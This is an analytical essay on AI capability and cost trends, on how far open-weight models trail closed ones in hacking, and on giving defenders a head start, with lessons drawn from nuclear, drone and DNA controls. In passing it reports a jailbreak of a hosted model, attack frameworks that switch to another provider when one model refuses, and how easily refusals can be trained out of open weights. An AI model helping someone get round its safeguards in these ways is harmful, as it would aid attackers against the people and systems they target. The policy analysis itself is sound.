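The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a single number, which lets researchers compare models that were never run on the same test. In Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and then to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score gained 16.5 points in the first 21 months and nearly 25 points in the next 21.

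The faster gain fits an April 2026 report by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. They looked for acceleration in four measures of capability, found strong evidence of it in three, and attributed it to reasoning models.

Point differences on such an index are harder to interpret than the order of the models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale from 4,605 test scores and checked how much it depended on ten tests that link older models to newer ones. Six of these tests behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking, but it changed the distances between models enough to cut one estimate of the price decline by more than half. We can therefore be confident that the frontier has risen, but less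 confident that a point gained in 2026 represents the same improvement as one gained in 2023.

### How fast prices are falling

To measure how quickly a capability gets cheaper, researchers usually hold a test score constant. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI models can do, defines the price of a capability as the least a user must spend to get a given score. This price has no finite value for a model that can't reach the score however much the user spends.

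Estimates of how fast this cost falls differ widely, partly because some researchers track the price of a token and others the cost of a whole task. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying study found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the test and score.

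But newer models often write long chains of reasoning, so a user may pay less for each token and still pay more for the answer. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues therefore multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it needed to complete a test. They found that the cost of a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. They attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

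Cost per task doesn't always fall more slowly than price per token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* describes two models that each solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost roughly a third as much overall. The price per token had therefore nearly tripled, even though the total cost fell.

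Zhu estimates a much slower decline. After adjustment for capability, the listed price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. The average listed price rose slightly, but buyers got more for their money because new models were more capable than the ones they replaced and cost about the same.

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall |
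|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a given score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of completing a test at a given score | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Listed prices per token across the market, adjusted for capability | About 1.7-fold |

Much of the difference comes from what each study tracks. Gundlach and colleagues follow the models that offer the best score for the money, while Zhu's main figure covers every model on sale that he could rate. But when he looked only at the cheapest model above a given performance level, the price still fell by just 37% to 57% a year. The period and the performance level also matter. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of the highest scores on one science test fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. In Zhu's data, two months in 2025 account for half the total decline, and prices did not fall in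 the first seven months of 2026.

Whether completing a whole task is getting cheaper remains disputed. Zhu cites an Epoch study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. His own task data cover only 14 of the 87 models in that study, and he could not tell from them whether the cost per task had risen or fallen. In the November version of his paper, he withdrew a result on this question that had appeared in the August version.

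These differences would greatly change a forecast. Someone who can afford only a hundredth of today's price for a task would wait about two and a half years if the price fell sixfold a year, but nine years at Zhu's rate. These are prices for using a model, so they can't replace the training costs in the earlier table.

Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available models, by contrast, became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held cost constant, about half of the apparent progress on the science test disappeared, but the effect was much smaller for programming and mathematics. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found no slowdown in the growth of the longest tasks that models could complete for between a quarter and a thirty-second of what a person would cost. Higher spending therefore explains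 some of the improvement in the best models, but how much depends on the kind of work.

### Do drones and DNA synthesis follow the same pattern?

The access and performance effects aren't specific to AI. Better batteries and chips make drones cheaper for hobbyists and also help armies that can pay for much better aircraft. In DNA synthesis, standard genes became cheaper while suppliers learned to make longer and more difficult sequences. The fourth claimed difference is therefore wrong if it means that only AI has a frontier that moves while older abilities get cheaper.

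AI seems to be getting cheaper faster than DNA synthesis did. A laboratory with a hundredth of the necessary budget would have to wait 3.3 years if costs fell fourfold annually, but about twelve years if they fell at the rate gene-length DNA did between 2003 and 2017.

The larger difference is that an AI developer can share a finished product by publishing its weights. Others get the model that its training budget paid for, though they still need chips to run it. If the maker of the best drone published its design, competitors would still have to build every aircraft.

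A forecaster who applies a hardware cost curve to AI could therefore expect gradual change and miss the sudden change when a developer publishes weights near the frontier. The forecaster could also make an accurate forecast about one fixed capability but overlook the more capable models that arrive in the meantime.

### When a better model protects people

Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use their advantage for defence. Whether this works depends on the type of harm. Some harms depend on how good the attacker's model is compared with the defender's, but others become possible once the attacker's model reaches a certain level, even if the defender has a far better one.

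Security flaws in software often belong to the first kind. If defenders have the better model, they can find and repair flaws before a weaker model can exploit them. As long as defenders stay ahead, both sides' models can improve without much increase in harm. Large developers can also run more copies of their models at once, which may help even when the attacker's model is nearly as good.

But a company that owns a powerful model may have no reason to protect other people with it. Pilz and colleagues note that governments may have to pay for defensive work, and that some of it would require access to sensitive networks or private messages. Software fixes also have to reach the people who need them. A hospital that hasn't updated its software is still vulnerable to a flaw that a better model found last year.

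This kind of defence is less promising in biology. Pilz and colleagues write that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. The attacker needs only enough ability to make something that harms a human body, and human bodies don't become more resistant as frontier models improve.

Dangers within the same subject can fall on different sides of this division. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) list dangers that depend on a fixed level of ability, including reliable help with reproducing a known software flaw, automated phishing, and guidance that takes a novice through key steps towards a weapon. There may be no such fixed level for how many targets an attacker can reach or how well an attack adapts to active defenders. They add that attack and defence may require different skills. A model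 that is better at finding flaws is not necessarily better at helping to repair them, so a higher overall score doesn't prove defenders are ahead.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes an optimistic view of the risk that open models might escape human control. It argues that a closed frontier about six months ahead would give people time to prepare, and that defenders would still have the advantage afterwards. It presents deliberate misuse of open models as a greater concern. For harms that need only a fixed level of ability, the lead helps only if defenders use it to build lasting protection, such as a vaccine. Pilz and colleagues also suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on DNA orders, which could still work after the dangerous knowledge had spread.

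### Do old open models become harmless?

If the frontier keeps rising, a model that looked dangerous on release may seem harmless a few years later. Being unable to recall its weights would then be much less serious, because every copy would eventually become obsolete.

The flaw in this argument is that a program that can't compete with newer programs can still be effective against people. A chess program that could beat the world champion in the 1990s would lose to a modern program but still beat almost any human player. Similarly, an old language model may write deceptive messages that a modern email filter would catch but that still fool someone without such a filter.

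Some old models should become less dangerous. If defenders have fixed all the flaws that a 2026 model can find, an attacker who runs it in 2030 will get little from it. This depends on people continuing to install the fixes, and equipment that its maker no longer updates will remain vulnerable.

Attackers may also stop using a model because they have found a better one. The old model then adds little risk of its own, but the world is no safer, because the better model can do everything the old one could.

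A downloaded model can also become more capable after release, because users can fine-tune it or give it new tools. Cheaper hardware lets more people run it. A model that could help someone cross a fixed threshold at release can still do so years later, probably at lower cost.

### The argument that cheap models will catch up

Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to stay ahead unless performance reaches a ceiling or extra computation brings sharply diminishing returns. In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns will eventually erase most of the lead. They start from training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text, so a lower loss is better. Their formula for the lowest loss a developer can get from C calculations is

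L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 remains however much the developer spends, because nobody can predict text perfectly. More computation reduces only the part above 1.7, and each further reduction takes more computation than the last.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from the same improvements in chips and algorithms. The table applies these figures to several dates.

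| Years | Leader's budget | Small developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap between the leader and the small developer is widest after a little more than three years. It then shrinks, even though the leader spends vastly more, because the leader has almost no loss left to remove while the small developer keeps improving. Under an older estimate of how loss responds to computation, the gap is widest after about ten years. The gap would close sooner if the leader's spending stopped growing.

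The argument assumes that both developers train on the same kind of data and share progress in chips and algorithms, which Josephson's findings call into question. It also assumes that loss corresponds to something people care about. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny difference in loss may hide a large difference in ability, because only a few tokens in a large body of text test a skill such as arithmetic. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for models trained on practice tasks or on data from other models, because these models may acquire skills that human text doesn't contain. Frontier developers now rely heavily on such training.

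Their evidence from real models was limited. They found that models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best scores on a widely used test. But that is the price of running a model, and small training budgets were harder to study. Using parameter count as a rough substitute for training cost, they found that the gap was either steady or growing, and called the data inconclusive.

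Fogelson and colleagues, including all three original authors, have since narrowed the claim. They show that whether the small developer catches up depends on how we measure ability. On any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, it eventually does, because both developers end up close to the maximum. If the measure has no maximum, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which rises by only about 0.7 when the amount of computation is squared.

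The two kinds of measure can describe the same model. Suppose a single mistake ruins a task with many steps. A model that gets 99% of the steps right and one that gets 99.9% right differ by less than one percentage point, but the first has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and the second a task of about 693. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers with AI assistants. One checks the work every few hours and will eventually notice little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will keep noticing a difference.

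### What would settle the disagreement

If a danger depends on a fixed level of ability, both arguments imply that small developers will eventually reach that level, whether or not the leader is still far ahead by then. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of the *Meek Models* paper for general readers, concludes that governments may need to look beyond controls on computing power to data, algorithms and new research. The disagreement matters more for plans to use better models to protect people from weaker ones, because those plans need a lasting gap between the two.

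The most direct evidence would come from training new models each year on the same small budget and comparing them with the best models available. The test should measure results that matter to an attacker or a defender, such as how long an attack a model can complete or how many flaws it can repair for $1,000. A test with a maximum score wouldn't show whether the gap is closing, because the scores would converge even if the leader's practical advantage kept growing. The comparison would have to run for many years, since *Meek Models* predicts that the gap will widen before it closes.

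It would also help to know whether and how quickly small developers still get the latest algorithms. If the leaders keep the best ones secret, a small developer's progress could slow enough to delay any convergence by years.

The last thing to watch is the revenue that AI systems generate, which Fogelson and colleagues single out as an especially important measure. Leaders can keep increasing their training budgets only if better models bring in enough money to cover the spending. If customers stop paying more for better models, the leaders' spending will slow and smaller developers will catch up sooner, even in areas where ability has no limit.

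## How long defenders have before a capability spreads

Published weights can cut a small developer's wait for a capability from years to months, which also leaves defenders less time. Estimating how long they have takes four steps:

1. Choose a capability and a level of it, such as completing a particular simulated attack.
2. Find the date when a closed model first reached that level.
3. Find the date when an open-weight model matched it.
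4. Add the time an attacker needs to put the open model to work.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* provides an example of this delay. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of the tasks in CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July, has since solved some too. The gap was therefore about four to seven months, depending on when in early 2026 the closed models first succeeded.

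The fourth step adds very little time for a skilled attacker with money, since Hyperstack was running K3 on rental machines a day after the release. Attackers with less skill or money would take longer, and any attacker still has to choose a target and get into its network.

Attackers may not have to wait for the weights. UK AISI / CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. An attacker could therefore have used K3 through Moonshot's hosted service before the weights came out, though Moonshot might have closed the account.

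When a capability is new, the third date is still in the future, so forecasters have to estimate it from how long open models took to match earlier capabilities.

### How far open models trail

The broadest estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI repeated the analysis in May 2026 and found an average lag of four months since January.

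For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model available and found the last date when the frontier was not significantly better than that model. They counted the time since that date as the day's lag, then averaged the lags over the whole period.

Open models lag closed ones by an average of four months or six, depending on what counts as catching up. Because test scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the scores. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from five months earlier. K2.6 could still count as a match because the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely. The average lag rises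 to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

The lag for hacking may differ from the general lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

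AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had few such networks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

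AISI concluded from these results that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking.

AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other capabilities or to predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. One such prediction would be a date between August and November, four to seven months after Mythos Preview's April 2026 debut.

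Tests of Kimi K3 in July support that caution. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. They also tested models on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The strongest models turned about 20 of these into exploits that could run any code on the target, while K3 managed none.

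The newest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026). GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's hacking index, matched the score that the best closed model had reached six to seven months earlier. The narrowing that AISI reported in July may therefore not have lasted, although the two organisations use different tests.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the American government's testing centre, gives separate figures for hacking and for overall ability. The table compares all of these estimates.

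| Estimate | Open models compared | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available, 2023–2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
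| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

CAISI found a shorter lag for hacking than for general ability, while Epoch's main estimates suggest the opposite. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the hacking lag by applying a standard correction to the general lag.

### Why matching scores can mislead

Average lags also hide large differences between capabilities. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

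Tuning for well-known tests can make the lag look shorter than it is. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On a public programming test, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 87% for Opus 4.8. The gap was wider on a private test that asks models to rewrite programs in another language, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on the private test than the older Opus 4.6.

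Developers of closed models also don't always release their best ones. Edwards and Emberson note that this can hide part of the gap, since the real frontier may be further ahead than the public one. The extra time helps defenders only if the developer tells them what its unreleased model can do.

The time an open model takes to match a past closed model also doesn't show how far away the current frontier is. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. By then, the best closed model scored 60. An open model won't necessarily take another 3.4 months to reach that score.

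Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A determined attacker might spend weeks on prompts and tools for one task.

An attacker may also be able to make up for an unreliable model by running it many times. AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. At these list prices, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repetition would help less against a real company than on the simulated network, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

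All of these measurements apply only to attackers who wait for an open model. Those who steal a closed model's weights or distil its abilities may get the capability sooner.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available an adaptation buffer. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

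Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous capability, or researchers can forecast it earlier so that preparations start sooner. She thought biology had already reached this stage when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Much of the preparation she suggests doesn't involve AI. Governments could stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring, or help power and water companies rework their security. She offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in either field.

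A buffer may still be too short. Toner worries about several new threats arriving at once, and about new techniques that suddenly make already released models much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 is a modest example of the second problem. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced it entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and it became so much better at finding and exploiting flaws that the company delayed releasing the weights for safety testing. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another organisation with enough data and computing power could have attempted something similar without that delay.

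### Project Glasswing

Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026 to help them find and fix flaws in their own software. The partners include Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes such managed access as a way to give defenders a capability before attackers get it.

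After finding a flaw, developers have to write a repair and check that it doesn't break anything else, and then the people who run the affected systems have to test and install it. Ee and Kraprayoon point to a faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports around the world in 2024. They argue that AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws much more than their repair, which could leave developers with more known flaws than they can handle.

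Most of the public evidence about Mythos Preview concerns exploiting software flaws rather than finding or fixing them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. These results show why attackers would want the model, but they provide little evidence of how much faster it helps a company fix its software.

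Glasswing's partners are also among the organisations best able to use it. Hospitals, water companies and port authorities, by contrast, often have old systems and few security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon recommend that governments decide which of them need help first, pay for tools suited to their work, and send engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems.

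To judge whether Glasswing made good use of its head start, we would need to know how many flaws its partners had repaired before an open model could find the same ones. Ee and Kraprayoon, writing two months after the launch, give no count. In July 2026 the White House introduced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for flaws found with AI. Commey notes that the White House said in its announcement that the clearing house had begun receiving and ranking reports, but gave no repair times. The number of flaws found is a poor substitute for repair data, because it rises even when repairs fall behind.

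Counting the systems that have a repair installed is more useful than counting completed repairs, which could be too optimistic. A published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and some users will not have installed it yet. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

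### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey models a policy in which a developer gives a model to selected defenders first and publishes the weights τ years later. The head start works only if the defenders have their protection in place before the weights come out and before sophisticated adversaries get an adequate substitute some other way. If μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and λ the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, both per year, the chance of success is

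μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before the adversaries if there were no release date. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release.

Suppose the window is four months (τ = 1/3) and adversaries need four months on average (λ = 3). In Commey's baseline, defenders need 4.8 months on average (μ = 2.5). The first part is then 0.45 and the second 0.84, which gives defenders a 38% chance of success. If they need only two months on average (μ = 6), the chance rises to 63%.

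These inputs are illustrative. Commey assumed the value of 2.5. The four-month figure for adversaries matches Epoch's average lag, but that lag describes published models, not the progress of real attackers.

The table keeps λ at 3 and varies the length of the window.

| Defenders' average time | Four-month window | Eight-month window | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (μ = 1) | 18% | 23% | 25% |
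| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 months (μ = 6) | 63% | 67% | 67% |

Doubling the window helps much less than speeding up deployment, because adversaries keep looking for substitutes regardless of the release date. Commey gives a more extreme case in which defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. With a one-year window, defenders then succeed about 11% of the time, and an endless window hardly improves their chances.

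The formula assumes that each side's chance of finishing in a given month stays the same however long it has been trying. With an average of four months, adversaries have a 22% chance of getting a substitute in the first month. That may be realistic for theft, which could happen at any time, but not for adversaries waiting for another developer to release an open model. If they could get nothing until the four months were over, defenders would succeed 57% of the time at μ = 2.5 and 86% at μ = 6. The assumption about timing therefore matters nearly as much as the speed of deployment.

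The model also assumes that the two sides progress independently, which excludes events that help both at once, such as the release of a new open AI model. It treats a substitute as either adequate or useless. It leaves out failed repairs, organisations that install repairs late, and leaks from the selected defenders. Because it follows a single representative deployment, a 38% chance of success does not mean that 38% of systems would be safe.

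### When restriction delays defenders more

Many defenders would not be selected for access. If a developer keeps its model restricted, these defenders also have to find a substitute. They may take longer than adversaries because a hospital, for example, has to stay within the law and its budget, while a criminal group can steal weights or buy access through an intermediary.

Commey measures a group's access as the expected time it has the capability, with later years counting for less:

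A = λ/(ρ(λ + ρ))

λ is the rate at which that group finds substitutes, and ρ is the discount rate, which sets how quickly later years count for less. Since A rises with λ, restriction gives adversaries an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In Commey's baseline, adversaries take about 12.6 months on average to find a substitute, and defenders take about 17.1. Restriction therefore delays both groups compared with immediate release, but it delays defenders about four and a half months longer.

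This does not by itself make release the better choice, because the comparison leaves out people who would misuse the model if they could easily get it, but who couldn't find a substitute. Release gives them almost the whole capability at once. Restricting the model could be worthwhile for that reason alone, even if it did little to stop a hostile government.

Adversaries may also get more use out of the model than defenders. Release raises a group's expected capability t years later by q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to the group, λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, and e^(−λt) is the chance that it would still have none without the release. Commey gives an example in which adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (λ = 2 against 0.5) but the model is five times as useful to them. After one year, release has added 0.68 to the adversaries'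 expected capability and 0.61 to the defenders'.

To compare policies, Commey also considers the benefits of wider access and the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights. In the baseline, adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, yet the best policy is to give selected defenders a head start before releasing the weights. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second. The best head start is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, partly because the calculation capped the head start at two years.

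Other assumptions favour other policies. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and release with minimal safeguards in 7%. These shares depend on the range of values Commey allowed for each input, so they are not probabilities. Permanent restriction was best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones.

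Better estimates would require data that Commey says nobody has yet collected, including how long adversaries take to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. He recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones such as tested repairs and the number of systems they protect. If developers kept such records, it would also be possible to estimate μ for the next model.

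## Which lessons from earlier technologies hold for AI

A head start for defenders is more useful if older ways of limiting harm still work once a capability has spread. Six lessons from earlier technologies come up often in arguments about AI. As in the four-step test, each lesson applies only if AI has the property it relies on. This often differs between hosted models and open weights, and sometimes between physical and purely digital harms.

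### High cost keeps most people out

Cost is one reason so few countries have built nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide, so inspectors can act when a country makes the material. This works because latecomers also have to pay for such plants, and because no country can copy another's stock of uranium.

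The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is a "normal" technology. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that the need for enriched uranium made nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable, although the controls also took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. They find no such bottleneck in AI, because the main techniques for building it are widely known.

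Toner makes the same point by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb, and the level of enrichment, kept falling. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The cost of training a model with a fixed capability has been falling similarly. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, report that two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

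The best counterargument is that cost still keeps nearly everyone away from the frontier, including some rich companies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) uses Epoch AI's estimates to put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. By 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model had been trained with more than 10²⁶. But the best Chinese open models trail the frontier by months, so a shortage of computing power has not delayed them by long.

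Toner reconciles these observations by separating two aims. A government can realistically limit who builds the largest computing clusters, which can contain hundreds of thousands of chips. But high cost won't help it stop somebody from running eight chips in a basement.

So the lesson is a fair guide to who will reach a capability first, but a poor one to who will have it a few years later. Users of a hosted model pay only for their answers, so the provider's choice of customers keeps people out far more than the price does. Anyone who downloads open weights pays only to run them, and that cost is an obstacle mainly for the largest models.

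### Built-in limits restrain users

Some drones have geofencing, software that compares the drone's position with a map and stops it from flying near places such as airports. The maker installs the limit once, and it applies to every flight. The limit restrains people only if it is hard to remove and they cannot buy an equally good drone without it.

The first condition holds only in part, because some hobbyists alter their drones' firmware. The limit also depends on the maker choosing to keep it. In January 2025, DJI stopped blocking flights in most restricted areas of the United States and began warning pilots instead.

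Geofencing helps most with careless drone owners, such as someone who doesn't realise an airport is nearby. A model's refusals similarly stop people who ask for something dangerous out of curiosity or on impulse, but a person planning an attack will look for a way around them.

With a hosted model, that usually means finding a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets the model to ignore its safeguards. In June 2026, a researcher at Amazon reported a jailbreak in Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). American officials feared it could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic suspended the model under a government order and restored it on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The built-in limit had apparently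 failed, but the provider could strengthen it for every customer at once.

The developer of an open-weight model can't do that, and users can remove its refusals with a little extra training. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay against restricting open models, acknowledges that undoing refusals is sometimes trivially easy. Bernardi and colleagues note that some developers leave safeguards out on purpose. Mistral, for example, has released weights without them so that users can test and refine their own.

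Besides training a model to refuse, a developer can build in a limit by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting model is closer to a drone with weak motors, which can't lift a heavy load whatever software its owner installs. Where such filtering works, the lesson can hold even for open weights, though so far the evidence for filtering is much better in biology than in hacking.

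Competition weakens every version of the lesson, because attackers can choose the model with the weakest limits. The attack program ARTEX makes this easy. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that, according to the program's documentation, it can connect to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. If one provider's model refuses, the attacker can try another. Built-in limits on hosted models therefore work well on ordinary users but are much less effective against determined ones.

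### Suppliers can screen physical inputs

A company that receives an order for synthetic DNA can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is before shipping anything. This screening controls the supply of an input, so it depends on attackers needing that input, on there being few suppliers, and on those suppliers recognising dangerous orders.

AI doesn't remove the need for physical inputs. Someone might learn from a model which DNA sequence to order, but they would still need a supplier or a synthesizer to get the DNA. This is true whether the model is hosted or downloaded.

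This may be why people who disagree about much else support screening. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions on models, want better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They also suggest asking trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help, to reveal gaps in the system. Toner gives DNA screening as an example of useful preparation, and AI Frontiers lists DNA companies and fertiliser sellers among those who should share responsibility for managing risk.

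Their agreement is not evidence that screening works. Direct evidence is hard to get, since nobody can count the people who gave up on an attack because they expected a supplier to refuse them. Indirect support comes from the history of weapons programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that export controls force a secret programme to buy equipment and materials from whoever will sell them. If the pieces don't work together, its scientists have to do more research, which exposes gaps in their knowledge and can delay or stop the programme. A control on materials can therefore be useful even if people sometimes get around it.

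AI could still undermine screening by making dangerous orders harder to recognise. A biological model might propose a sequence that works like a known toxin but looks different from anything on the supplier's list. An attacker could also divide an order among several companies, or use a benchtop machine whose maker never sees the sequence. Screening is still worth keeping, but suppliers will need to strengthen it by updating their methods as these models improve.

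The lesson is harder to apply to AI's own physical inputs. A company that rents out chips can ask customers who they are, but it learns less from an order than a DNA supplier does, because a translator and a hacker may rent the same machines. A model that runs on a laptop needs no rented chips at all. Screening inputs is therefore a sound precedent for preventing biological and chemical harm, but it is of little use against fraud or hacking.

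### Practical skill keeps misuse rare

This lesson is a forecast, so it has no control point. It predicts that many people can get hold of a dangerous technology but few can do harm with it, because the hardest part is a practical skill that instructions don't supply.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports this lesson with the history of the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed the weapon, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to produce it. The plant's staff received detailed protocols and samples but still needed five years to succeed. They could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions then took another three years of testing, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

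The missing ingredient was tacit knowledge, know-how that people can't fully put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes several kinds. For example, individuals may do something essential without realising it, and a team may know more together than its members do separately. She argues that AI supplies only more instructions, and that a novice can't tell which of them are wrong.

The Soviet case may exaggerate the obstacle for a small group. Staff at Stepnogorsk were trying to produce a military weapon, while terrorists might accept something smaller and less reliable. A group using an AI model can also ask it questions, which isn't possible with a written protocol.

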